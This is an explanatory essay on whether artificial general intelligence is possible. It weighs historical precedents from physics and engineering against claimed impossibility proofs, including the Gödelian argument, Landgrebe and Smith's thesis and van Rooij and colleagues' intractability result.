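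## How often have other searches found what seemed possible?

Alien life is one of many things that people have expected to find because nothing seemed to rule them out. Physicists have looked for several others. They found one within a year but still haven't found another after almost a century. Engineers have also tried to build things that were known to be possible from examples in nature, such as flying machines. People who argue about AGI cite precedents from both fields, some of which resemble AGI much more closely than others.

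### Everything not forbidden

The principle of plenitude is the doctrine that whatever can exist does exist. Plato and Leibniz held versions of it, while Aristotle thought that something could be possible and never exist. In *Physics and the Totalitarian Principle* (2019), the historian of science Helge Kragh traces the idea into modern physics, where it became the claim that anything the laws of nature allow must happen or exist. Physicists call this the totalitarian principle. They often state it as "Everything not forbidden is compulsory", the words of a notice over the tunnels of an ant colony in T. H. White's novel *The Once and Future King*.

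Many physicists credit the principle to Murray Gell-Mann, who later proposed quarks, but Kragh considers this essentially a myth. In a 1956 footnote, Gell-Mann made a narrower assumption, that any process among particles subject to the strong nuclear force takes place with appreciable probability unless a conservation law forbids it. (A conservation law says that some total, such as electric charge, stays constant.) He also warned that the assumption was "somewhat dangerous", because laws that nobody had yet discussed might forbid some processes that physicists thought were allowed.

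His warning applies to every argument that starts from the premise that nothing we know of rules something out. Early in the twentieth century, for example, physicists knew of no reason why a hydrogen atom couldn't carry a slight electric charge, but theories of the 1970s provided one.

The step from "allowed" to "real" is most convincing for events that have a great many chances to happen. In quantum mechanics an allowed event generally has some probability, so it will almost certainly occur if the circumstances recur often enough. This reasoning doesn't extend to everything that is possible. Kenneth Ford, who popularised the principle in the 1960s, remarked that scientists shouldn't look for a law to explain why the Earth has only one moon. Kragh concludes that the principle is useful for suggesting hypotheses but unconvincing as a statement about what exists.

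Some versions of the principle are also impossible to test. If a possible thing only has to exist somewhere at some time, no failure to find it counts against the principle. The same is true of a prediction that AGI will exist eventually. Deutsch's claim that people can achieve whatever no law forbids, if they have the right knowledge, is weaker because it doesn't imply that they ever will.

### Seven cases from physics

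Most of the cases in this table come from Kragh's history.

| What people looked for or tried to make | Why it seemed possible | How long it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antielectron | Dirac's theory of the electron implied it (1931) | One year | Found in 1932 |
| Muon neutrino | It would explain why an expected decay never happened | A few years | Found in 1962 |
| Magnetic monopole | Quantum theory permits it (1931) | 95 years so far | Not found |
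| Proton decay | Theories that unify the forces imply it (1974) | About 50 years so far | Not seen |
| Tachyon | Relativity seemed to permit it (1962) | About 20 years of wide interest | Not found |
| Antihydrogen | Both of its parts exist and attract each other | 40 years after the discovery of the antiproton | Made in 1995, unknown in nature |
| Negative-index material | A theorist worked out its properties in the late 1960s | Three to four decades | Made, unknown in nature |

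Paul Dirac predicted the antielectron and the magnetic monopole in the same paper. The antielectron has the mass of an electron and the opposite charge. Dirac thought that people might make one in a laboratory but didn't expect to find any in nature. One turned up in nature the following year. A monopole would be a magnetic north or south pole on its own. Dirac found nothing in quantum theory that ruled it out and wrote that "one would be surprised if Nature had made no use of it", but nobody has found one yet.

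Physicists have good reasons to keep looking. Mitsou (2026), in *Magnetic monopoles*, explains that a monopole would account for the fact that electric charge comes only in whole multiples of a basic unit. In suitable units, Dirac's condition is

*e* × *g* = *n* ÷ 2

where *e* is the electric charge of an electron, *g* is the magnetic charge of the monopole and *n* is a whole number. In 1974 Gerard 't Hooft and Alexander Polyakov strengthened the case by showing independently that a whole class of unified theories requires monopoles. On 14 February 1982 a detector at Stanford registered a signal of exactly the right size, its only one in 151 days. Later detectors never confirmed it, and a mechanical disturbance may have been responsible.

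But the searches have covered only a small part of the range of masses that monopoles might have. The ones that unified theories require would have a mass of at least about 10¹⁵ GeV, roughly a million billion times that of a proton. *Ultra-peripheral Collisions* (2026) describes searches at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for monopoles in the intense magnetic fields around colliding lead nuclei. Those searches exclude masses up to between 75 and 120 GeV, depending on the experiment and the model. They are not evidence against the much heavier monopoles of unified theories, which no foreseeable accelerator could produce.

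The search for proton decay has been much more thorough. The simplest theory that unified the forces, published in 1974, implied that protons last about 10³⁰ years on average. According to the *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026), detectors in the United States and Japan had ruled this out by the end of the 1980s. Physicists test such long lifetimes by watching an enormous number of protons for a few years. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020) used data from Super-Kamiokande, a water tank in a Japanese mine. The data were equivalent to watching 450,000 tonnes of water for one year. That much water contains about 1.5 × 10³⁵ protons, so about 150,000 of them would have decayed if the lifetime implied by the 1974 theory were correct.

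The team found no candidate for the decay that many unified theories favour, in which a proton turns into an antielectron and a particle called a pion. They concluded that a proton takes more than 2.4 × 10³⁴ years on average to decay in this way. In *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0*, Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026) looked for two other decays and found one candidate for each, which is compatible with false alarms from other particles. Some unified theories allow longer lifetimes, so proton decay has not been ruled out. A detector with more than eight times the sensitive mass will start work in 2028.

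Tachyons are hypothetical particles that travel faster than light. Until the 1960s most physicists thought that relativity ruled them out. In 1962 three physicists argued that relativity only prevents things from accelerating past the speed of light, so a particle that had always been faster would break no law. In *Tachyons Before Tachyons* (2025), Kragh reports that interest peaked in 1978, when 44 papers had "tachyon" or a variant in the title. Searches for tachyons found nothing. Paradoxes about effects that come before their causes remained, and tachyons seemed impossible to reconcile with quantum mechanics. By the end of the century most physicists had returned to the view that nothing travels faster than light. Tachyons may therefore have been forbidden all along, a possibility Gell-Mann had warned about.

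Robert Ehrlich (2022) disagrees, arguing in *A Review of Searches for Evidence of Tachyons* that some neutrinos may be tachyons, though he claims only circumstantial evidence. He also recounts the best-known false alarm, in which a European team reported in 2011 that neutrinos had covered 732 kilometres about 61 billionths of a second faster than light would. The causes turned out to be a loose cable and a clock that ran fast.

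A single neutrino of extremely high energy now gives a much stricter limit. If it had travelled faster than light, it would have lost energy by giving off other particles. The limit in *Recent advances on multimessenger astrophysics* (2025) implies that such neutrinos can exceed the speed of light by at most about two parts in 10²². *KM3-230213A* (2026), a review named after the neutrino, calls the constraints from this event the most stringent to date. But a tachyon would speed up as it lost energy, so high-energy neutrinos are a poor place to look for one.

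Physicists discovered a law they had missed in the case of the muon neutrino. Muons are heavy relatives of electrons, and theorists expected about one in 10,000 to decay into an electron and a particle of light. No known conservation law forbade this, but careful experiments never recorded it. Leon Lederman concluded that some unknown law must be preventing it. The explanation was that neutrinos come in more than one type, and the muon's type can't cancel out the electron's. In 1962 Lederman and his colleagues confirmed that the muon type exists.

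An undiscovered law could prevent AGI in the same way only if it allowed general intelligence in brains, since people have it, but prevented it in anything people could build. Penrose's proposal comes closest to this, but it rules out only ordinary computers.

This is also why monopoles and tachyons are poor analogies for AGI. By Bartha's test, an analogy needs a clear connection in the familiar case and no critical difference in the new one. In particle physics, the connection would have to be that particles exist if theory permits them, and the table shows how unreliable that inference is. AGI also differs from these particles because it has an existence proof and because people would have to build it rather than find it.

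### Things that people made first

Antihydrogen and negative-index materials are closer comparisons to AGI because people had to make them. An atom of antihydrogen has an antielectron and an antiproton. The laws of physics allow it to form in nature, but ordinary matter is everywhere and would destroy it on contact. A negative-index material bends light in the opposite direction from glass or water. The Russian physicist Victor Veselago described such materials in the late 1960s, and within about four decades researchers had built one out of small artificial structures.

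These cases fit a broad version of the principle of plenitude, which includes whatever people can create in a laboratory. Kragh points out that they don't fit the traditional version, which concerned what exists in nature. The broader version suits AGI better, and these two cases show that people can sometimes build things that don't exist in nature.

These cases are less encouraging about whether anyone will find out how to build general intelligence. In both, theorists could state exactly what the engineers had to produce. Antihydrogen required an antiproton and a positron at low enough energy to stay together, and Veselago's material had to respond to electric and magnetic fields in a particular way. Nobody can yet write a comparable specification for general intelligence, which is a critical difference by Bartha's test. However, AI researchers can study a working example, which Veselago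 could not.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Flight is the favourite precedent of people who expect AGI, and it too had working examples, in birds, bats and insects. Moravec compared AI with flight and noted that people had far surpassed these animals within a few decades of their first successes. He wrote that flight is heartbreakingly difficult with too little power for the weight, but that even a roof shingle will fly with enough power. Inventors could therefore start with a crude machine and refine it later, and he expected AI researchers to do the same once they had fast enough computers.

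The inference from birds to aeroplanes passes Bartha's test. A bird stays up because its wings push air downwards, and a wing made of wood or metal can do that too. People now understand flight well enough to know that feathers and flapping are unnecessary. But many early inventors, who had little to go on except birds, built flapping wings and tried to power them with their own muscles. Birds were good evidence that flying machines were possible, but they misled inventors about how to build one. Researchers still don't know for certain which features of the brain are essential to intelligence, as the shape of the wing is to flight, and which are incidental, like feathers.

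Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses historical data on engines to test Moravec's claim that power was the main obstacle to flight. It imagines a forecaster who expects powered flight at about the time engines match bird muscle in power per unit of weight. The data support the forecaster over a critic who replies that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, so it is presumptuous to expect engineers to work out the details soon after that date.

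The events of December 1903 complicate this result. Samuel Langley's aircraft, which had an engine of about 52 horsepower, fell into the Potomac at launch. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew with an engine of about 12 horsepower that weighed nearly as much as Langley's. They had spent years on gliders and wind-tunnel tests, and had learned how to control an aircraft in flight. Flying required a good enough engine, but beyond that point knowledge mattered more than extra power. This supports the 1976 reply to Moravec, which doubted that faster computers would be enough without better ideas.

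### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron splits a nucleus and releases two more neutrons, those can split two more nuclei, and so on. After 80 doublings, about 10²⁴ nuclei are splitting, roughly as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium.

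Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, often tells this story in discussions of AGI. He uses it to argue that people shouldn't rely on experts who call AGI impossible or far off for their safety, since one new idea can prove those experts wrong very quickly.

Rutherford knew that nuclei contain a lot of energy. He also knew that firing particles at them one at a time used far more energy than it released, and he concluded that nobody could get more energy out of nuclei than they put in. That was true of the methods he knew, but not of all possible methods. A critic who infers from the faults of present AI systems that no machine can be generally intelligent makes the same mistake.

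However, the story doesn't show that a missing idea exists whenever experts deny it. Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction, or whether any would. Chemists in Berlin didn't discover that uranium splits until the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the speech. A uranium nucleus releases between two and three neutrons on average when it splits. If the average had been below one for every element, Szilard's idea would have been useless and Rutherford would have been right. Nobody in 1933 could have inferred the number of neutrons from the overconfidence of experts.

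### Lead into gold

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists. The alchemists had extracted mercury from what looked like dirt, and this encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold. He thought AI had its own pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties".

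Dreyfus's clearest example was translation. Researchers had a mechanical dictionary working by 1954. Over the next ten years, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a system that translated well. Dreyfus quoted Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a researcher in the field, who explained that people had quickly solved many problems and so thought they were nearly finished, but the few problems left were the hard ones.

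This analogy depends on why the alchemists failed. Chemical reactions rearrange an atom's outer electrons, whereas changing one element into another means changing the nucleus, which typically takes around a million times as much energy. A better furnace would never have been enough, so success with mercury was no sign of progress towards gold. Dreyfus needed a similar barrier in AI. He proposed that people process information in three ways that a digital computer can't, including tolerating ambiguity. Machines now do well in all four areas of research he reviewed (games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition), so whatever held them back in 1965 wasn't like the barrier between chemistry and the nucleus. A barrier of that kind could still lie between these abilities and full general intelligence, but anyone arguing that it does would have to say what it is.

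Dreyfus's comparison with alchemy leaves out that the alchemists were right that transmutation is possible, though their methods could never have worked. In 1919 Rutherford reported that he had broken up nitrogen nuclei, in a reaction that turned out to produce oxygen. In 2025 a team at CERN reported that near misses between lead nuclei had knocked out enough protons to turn some of the nuclei into gold. The collider had made only about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold over four years, and the method will never pay for itself.

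A sceptic can use the comparison to argue that current methods won't produce AGI, or that success would cost too much, but not that AGI is impossible. Dreyfus himself didn't claim that it was. He wrote that major progress in the hardest areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the brain.

### The Sun and the power station

Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, releases the energy that powers the Sun, and by the end of the 1930s physicists had a good account of how. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which showed that people could cause fusion on a large scale. Yet there is still no commercial fusion power station. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet of fuel after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules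 from the grid.

The argument that fusion power is possible rests on an existing example, as the argument for AGI does, but engineers also have a detailed theory of fusion. Fusion power shows that a problem can remain unsolved for over 70 years after people know that a solution is physically possible and roughly what it involves.

But the Sun holds its fuel together by its own gravity, which no power station can do. It also produces little power for its size. A cubic metre at its centre gives off about 300 watts, less than the same volume of human bodies, and the Sun shines brightly only because it is enormous. Engineers who want a useful reactor have to get much more power from each cubic metre, at temperatures several times higher than those at the Sun's centre.

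The brain is a much more practical example to learn from than a star. It fits in a skull, uses very little power and does the work people want from AGI. Someone like Chirimuuta could reply that the brain depends on its chemistry as a star depends on its gravity, and that this chemistry would be too expensive to copy on computers. Even then, fusion would be a precedent for a long delay and a high cost, which are compatible with eventual success.

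### When is "no known obstacle" evidence?

Logic textbooks have long treated the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. Their standard example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." An argument that AGI must be possible because nobody has shown that it isn't looks very similar.

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that arguments from ignorance aren't all fallacies, and that the textbook examples are just weak arguments. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" can be quite convincing if researchers have tested the drug properly. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (2005), Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir give the example of a staff picnic. Someone asks whether Smith is coming, and the organiser answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. If nobody has replied to the invitation yet,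 this is almost no evidence that he is coming. If everyone has replied, he is coming. In between, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies.

They also tested whether people reason like this. Each of 72 students judged arguments about a library catalogue, hospital notes, newspaper archives and a train timetable. On a scale from 0 to 10, arguments with the same form as the one about ghosts scored 3.4 on average, but 6.2 in the library example. The students evidently gave arguments of this form some weight, and how much depended on the kind of record.

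Bayes' rule shows how much the absence of a known obstacle is worth. Let *h* be the prior probability that an obstacle exists, and *n* the probability that people would have noticed it by now if it did. For simplicity, suppose that nobody ever reports an obstacle that isn't there. If nobody has noticed one, the probability that it exists is

(1 − *n*) × *h* ÷ [(1 − *n*) × *h* + (1 − *h*)]

Suppose someone starts with a 20 percent probability that an obstacle exists. If people had a 90 percent chance of noticing it, their silence lowers that probability to about 2.4 percent. If they had only a 10 percent chance, it falls only to 18.4 percent, and if they had no chance, it stays at 20 percent. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) explain in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that the argument about ghosts is weak because nobody has a test that would reliably detect a ghost, and because most people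 think ghosts unlikely to begin with.

For AGI, *n* depends on the claim being argued. If the claim is that AGI is physically possible, any obstacle would have to be a law of nature that affects brains and computers at ordinary temperatures and energies. Physicists have tested those conditions more thoroughly than any others, so they would probably have noticed such a law. Its absence from their theories is good evidence that no such law exists, but not conclusive evidence, because the things they have tested are far simpler than a thinking brain.

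The same argument is much weaker for the claim that people can build AGI, because people usually discover practical obstacles by running into them. Medieval alchemists knew too little about matter to see why they couldn't turn lead into gold. The translation researchers of the 1950s learned which problems were hard only after they had solved the easy ones. Every serious attempt to build AGI raises *n*, because it is a chance to discover unknown obstacles. But these attempts can't reveal obstacles that arise only at a later stage than anyone has reached.

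The rule applies to sceptics too. The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an extract from a reply by the AI researcher Seymour Papert, accuses Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could do a job just because he could not imagine how one would. That inference is strong only if Dreyfus would probably have thought of the algorithm had it existed. For a method that took thousands of researchers several more decades to develop, the chance of that was close to zero.

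### Precedents that nobody remembers

A list of precedents can mislead even when every entry is accurate, because successes may be remembered more often than failures. Suppose 100 inventions once seemed possible and 10 of them worked. If people remember 90 percent of the successes but only 10 percent of the failures, they will remember nine of each. Someone who counts the remembered cases will estimate a success rate of 50 percent, when the true rate was 10 percent.

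Something like this surely happens with flight and nuclear power, which are well known because they changed the world. Rutherford's remark is famous because it was wrong, while hardly anyone quotes the thousands of experts who correctly dismissed hopeless ideas such as perpetual motion machines. Failures also enter the record more slowly, because a discovery settles the matter immediately, while a search for something that doesn't exist can remain "not found yet" indefinitely. The seven cases in the table have the same problem. Kragh acknowledges that his choice of examples was to some extent arbitrary, so the four successes among them don't give a general success rate.

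People also credit this style of reasoning with discoveries that it didn't produce. In 1969 the physicists Olexa-Myron Bilaniuk and George Sudarshan wrote that the totalitarian principle had guided physics to remarkable discoveries "from neutrinos to radio galaxies". Kragh checked the neutrino example. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the particle in 1930 to save the law of conservation of energy, because energy seemed to disappear in certain radioactive decays. He didn't argue that neutrinos must exist because nothing forbade them, and at first he didn't much believe in them.

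A fairer test would use predictions written down before the results were known. The same 1969 article contains two, because Bilaniuk and Sudarshan also applied the principle to magnetic monopoles and tachyons, which nobody had found yet. Neither has been found in the 57 years since.

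## Can it be proved that general AI is impossible or out of reach?

An unsuccessful search can always continue with better equipment, but a proof of impossibility ends it. Serious mathematicians stopped looking for a way to trisect every angle with ruler and compasses after Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that there isn't one. Critics of AI have claimed to prove something similar about thinking machines, using mathematical logic, the physics of complex systems or the theory of computation.

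### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. The theorem covers any formal system F that can do basic arithmetic and never contradicts itself. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, it would contradict itself. So F doesn't prove G, which means G is true.

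J. R. Lucas in 1961, and Roger Penrose in books from 1989 onwards, used this theorem to argue that no program can match a human mathematician:

1. Suppose some program could prove exactly what a human mathematician can prove.
2. That program is equivalent to a formal system F, so there is a sentence G that it can't prove.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. She can therefore establish something that the program can't, so the program didn't match her after all.

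The problem is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. A program can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if F captures everything the mathematician can prove, she can't prove F's consistency any more than the program can. Hilary Putnam made this objection to an earlier version of the argument in 1960, and it is still the standard one.

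Mathematicians do feel sure that their methods are consistent, but they have been wrong before. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms of logic. In 1902, while his second volume was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to him, showing that the axioms were inconsistent.

Lucas replied that people's contradictions are slips, which they correct when they notice them. But a program can also make slips and correct them, and Gödel's theorem puts no limit on what such a program might eventually get right. Alan Turing had already said in 1947 that a machine can't be both infallible and intelligent.

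Penrose tried again in 1994. He imagined a mathematician who supposes she is equivalent to F. She knows her own methods are sound, so she infers that F is sound, and from there she reaches a contradiction. Penrose concluded that she is not equivalent to F. Chalmers replied in 1995 that the mistake is her claim to know she is sound, because that claim leads any reasoner, machine or not, into contradiction.

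Even if a version of the Gödelian argument succeeded, it would matter little for AGI, which only has to match people at *nearly* all cognitive tasks. The Gödel sentence of a program as complicated as a brain would be far too long for anyone to read, and nobody's work depends on proving one.

### Can mathematics describe a brain?

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible because of what mathematics can't do. Landgrebe is an AI entrepreneur and Smith a philosopher. Their book is now in its second edition, with the same core argument as the first, where Landgrebe and Smith laid it out in numbered steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

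1. An AGI would have to be at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer that is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

They conclude that nobody will ever build an AGI, or even a machine with the general abilities of a crow. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

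A complex system, in the technical sense used here, exchanges energy with its surroundings, changes over time in ways that alter how its parts interact, and behaves differently in different contexts. The weather is complex by this standard, but a nuclear reactor in normal operation is merely complicated.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rely mainly on the claim that such systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a gamble from Ole Peters to show how the two averages can differ. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Someone who starts with £100 has four equally likely results after two rounds: £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, so players as a group gain. But a player who wins as often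 as he loses loses 10% of his money every two rounds. In the long run almost everybody loses nearly everything, while a few very lucky players keep the average up.

This matters for machine learning because a program learns from past cases. The usual statistical guarantee that it will do well on new cases holds only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations from new distributions, so no set of training data can be adequate.

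Engineers know this problem well, and it causes real failures. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a program will fail. People have no such guarantee either, and someone who grew up in a village can usually learn to live in a city. Non-ergodicity also doesn't stop a computer from simulating a process. A few lines of code can simulate Peters's gamble, including the ruin of most players. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example is too simple to generalise to real complex systems. If they are right, something other than non-ergodicity has to explain why nobody can model those systems.

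Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case when they criticise a popular argument that general AI is possible. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, over a bounded range of inputs, to any desired accuracy. Some people infer from this that a network could reproduce intelligent behaviour. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, the theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. It also assumes a fixed function and a fixed range of inputs.

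Their demand for prediction is harder to defend. Simon (2023) illustrates the point with the example of not knowing whether it will rain next Saturday, but you can cope with that by packing an umbrella. If people manage without accurate predictions of the world around them, a machine may be able to as well.

Deutsch argues that a universal computer could simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, reply that nobody can obtain the equations for the brain's dynamics or measure the starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They don't claim that the dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them, and they accept that their view is compatible with the brain being simulable in principle. So although they use the word "impossible", their thesis is about technological feasibility, not physical possibility. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain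 would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system. But that trajectory is one person's thinking, and a machine that reproduced an ordinary adult's thinking would be as intelligent as an ordinary adult.

The comparison with perpetual motion fails for a related reason. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because any such machine would break a law of thermodynamics, and nothing in nature does. Brains exist, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that they obey ordinary physics.

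### Rapaport's objections

The computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, attacks the second step. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) distinguishes simulating an ability from emulating it. Simulating it means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, while emulating it means going through the same internal steps. In his view, AGI needs only equivalent function. People vary a good deal in intelligence, and a machine needs to fall somewhere within that range.

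He also thinks Landgrebe and Smith ask for more accuracy than anyone needs. They write that self-driving cars require reliability that only a mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement, even if some of its accidents were of a new kind. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) adds that the brain has functions besides intelligence, and that nobody knows how much of the brain an emulation would have to include.

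Rapaport objects to the fourth step because the book repeatedly says that no *known* type of model, or no *existing* mathematics, fits a complex system. It doesn't follow that no future mathematics will. The thesis is supposed to be mathematical, but no theorem like Wantzel's supports it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the necessary discovery would have to be even more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as good as Heisenberg and Feynman thought it would never come. Their reply is a reason to expect a long wait, at least for exact models of complex systems.

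They have also denied that their argument requires perfection. They say mathematics can't capture, at any level of exactness, how even a foraging parrot masters a new situation. This answers Rapaport by making the claim stronger, which also makes it easier to test.

### What machines were never going to do

Conversation provides the best test, because the two made a definite prediction about it before chatbots became good. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no machine could master human dialogue, that AGI would have to master it, and that AGI was therefore impossible. They listed three "insurmountable hurdles":

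- Dialogue doesn't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model.
- It varies so much that nobody could ever collect enough training data.
- Much of what speakers mean is implicit, and a machine can't recover it all from their words.

They also said that to succeed, a machine would have to talk with a person about an open-ended variety of topics, without the person having to make a special effort because it was a machine. Siri and Alexa, the leading examples at the time, didn't come close to meeting this standard.

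By 2026 people routinely talked to chatbots in ordinary language about almost anything. In a 2025 experiment, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was which. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to adopt a persona. The conversations were short, and the test didn't cover tone of voice or long acquaintance. Still, machines now meet the 2019 standard for everyday conversation in text. The argument implied that they couldn't, so at least one of its premises must be wrong or much weaker than it looked.

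Landgrebe and Smith haven't conceded this. They answer that a chatbot computes likely continuations of a text and understands none of it. That may be true, but in 2019 they explicitly set consciousness aside and asked only whether machines could interpret complex texts and hold conversations. Their original claim was also about dialogue "in its full generality", so one can always insist that machines still can't handle some kind of conversation. Defended this way, the prediction is very hard to refute, but it is also of little interest to anyone who wants to know what machines will be able to do.

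Landgrebe and Smith's newer predictions have had less time to be tested. They expect that machines will not cope with tests whose material is absent from their training data. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games count against this, although those games, unlike real life, have fixed rules. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machines cannot acquire practical skill, which people use without being able to describe it, because suitable training data could never exist. Robots can generate some data by practising, but nobody has shown that this is enough for general skill. The claim about crows is hard to assess because language models solve many problems that no crow could, but a crow flies, finds food and avoids cats, and no robot does all three.

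Landgrebe and Smith also attack the evidence from benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from a well-known programming test and found that 59.4 percent had serious flaws. But Landgrebe and Smith accept that a flawed test doesn't show that an ability is absent, and say it would be a mistake to count such flaws as support for their thesis.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

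Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more formal argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so they don't dispute that a machine could think in principle. They claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow too fast with the size of the problem. They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

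In their proof, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia. She can observe what people do in any situation as often as she likes, without errors or bias in the data, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They reason that if she can't succeed, real engineers with worse data can't either.

Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, has a precise definition. She gets a way of drawing samples from a distribution D, where each sample pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b*. She also gets a maximum length for her program. Within that length she must find a program A such that

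Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B*ₛ*] ≥ |B*ₛ*| ÷ |B| + ε(*n*)

Here B is the set of all behaviours, B*ₛ* is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*, and *n* measures how long a description of the situation can be. The fraction is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, that chance is 1 percent, and the program has to beat it by a margin of ε. The margin and the probability that her method finds such a program can both be small, but neither may shrink faster than 1 ÷ *nᵈ* for some fixed *d*.

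The bar is therefore very low, which makes the result more striking. A program could behave absurdly most of the time and still pass.

The proof works by reduction: it shows that anyone who could do Dr. Ingenia's task efficiently could also solve a problem already known to be hard. That problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples of strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label that is also 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. With an efficient method for AI-by-Learning, one could proceed roughly as follows:

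1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the only suitable behaviour. With two possible behaviours, random guessing succeeds half the time.
2. Run the learning method on the samples to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh samples. If it clearly beats a coin, a perfect short program must exist. If many attempts produce nothing better than a coin, there is almost certainly no such program.

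Step 3 takes a manageable number of samples. With 100,000 labels, a program that is right 51 percent of the time gets about 51,000 right, while guessing by coin flip almost never gets more than 50,600 right.

In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as fitting a school's lessons into a timetable without clashes. An efficient method for any NP-hard problem could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently, and nobody has found such a method in decades of trying. Because Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to AI-by-Learning, AI-by-Learning is at least as hard.

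### Arbitrary data and human data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the letter D changes meaning in van Rooij and colleagues' argument. When they introduce the task, D describes how people behave, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a computer could sample from efficiently. The proof establishes that no efficient method can learn *every* such distribution. Computer scientists have known results of that sort since the 1980s, and these results don't show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that are hard to learn.

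To expose the gap in the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The same reasoning would also "prove" that no program can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

Timetabling shows the same difference between a class of problems and one member of it. Timetabling in general is NP-hard, but a school with three teachers and plenty of rooms can make its timetable by hand. Showing that a particular problem is hard requires facts about that problem.

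D isn't completely arbitrary, because the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and her colleagues consider this restriction significant, and it fits their assumption that human behaviour comes from a computation. But it still allows distributions that look nothing like human behaviour, such as streams of gibberish or the output of functions that cryptographers design to be unpredictable. Human behaviour is more structured than that, since chess players make legal moves and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences.

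Guerzhoy considers repairing the proof by arguing that some human behaviour might be as unpredictable as a cipher, but doubts that this would produce an interesting result. People can encrypt messages by hand, and no program could learn to predict the result without the secret key. However, another person couldn't predict it either, so an AGI wouldn't need to. It would only have to encrypt messages when given the key, and the instructions for doing that are easy to learn.

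The large number of possible situations doesn't help the proof much. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger SE Gyges reports that van Rooij and colleagues count about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation, and compares this with creationists' calculations that a working protein could never arise by chance. Neither calculation accounts for the tendency of things that work to resemble other things that work. There are more than 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, yet computers classify such photographs well because similar pictures usually show similar things.

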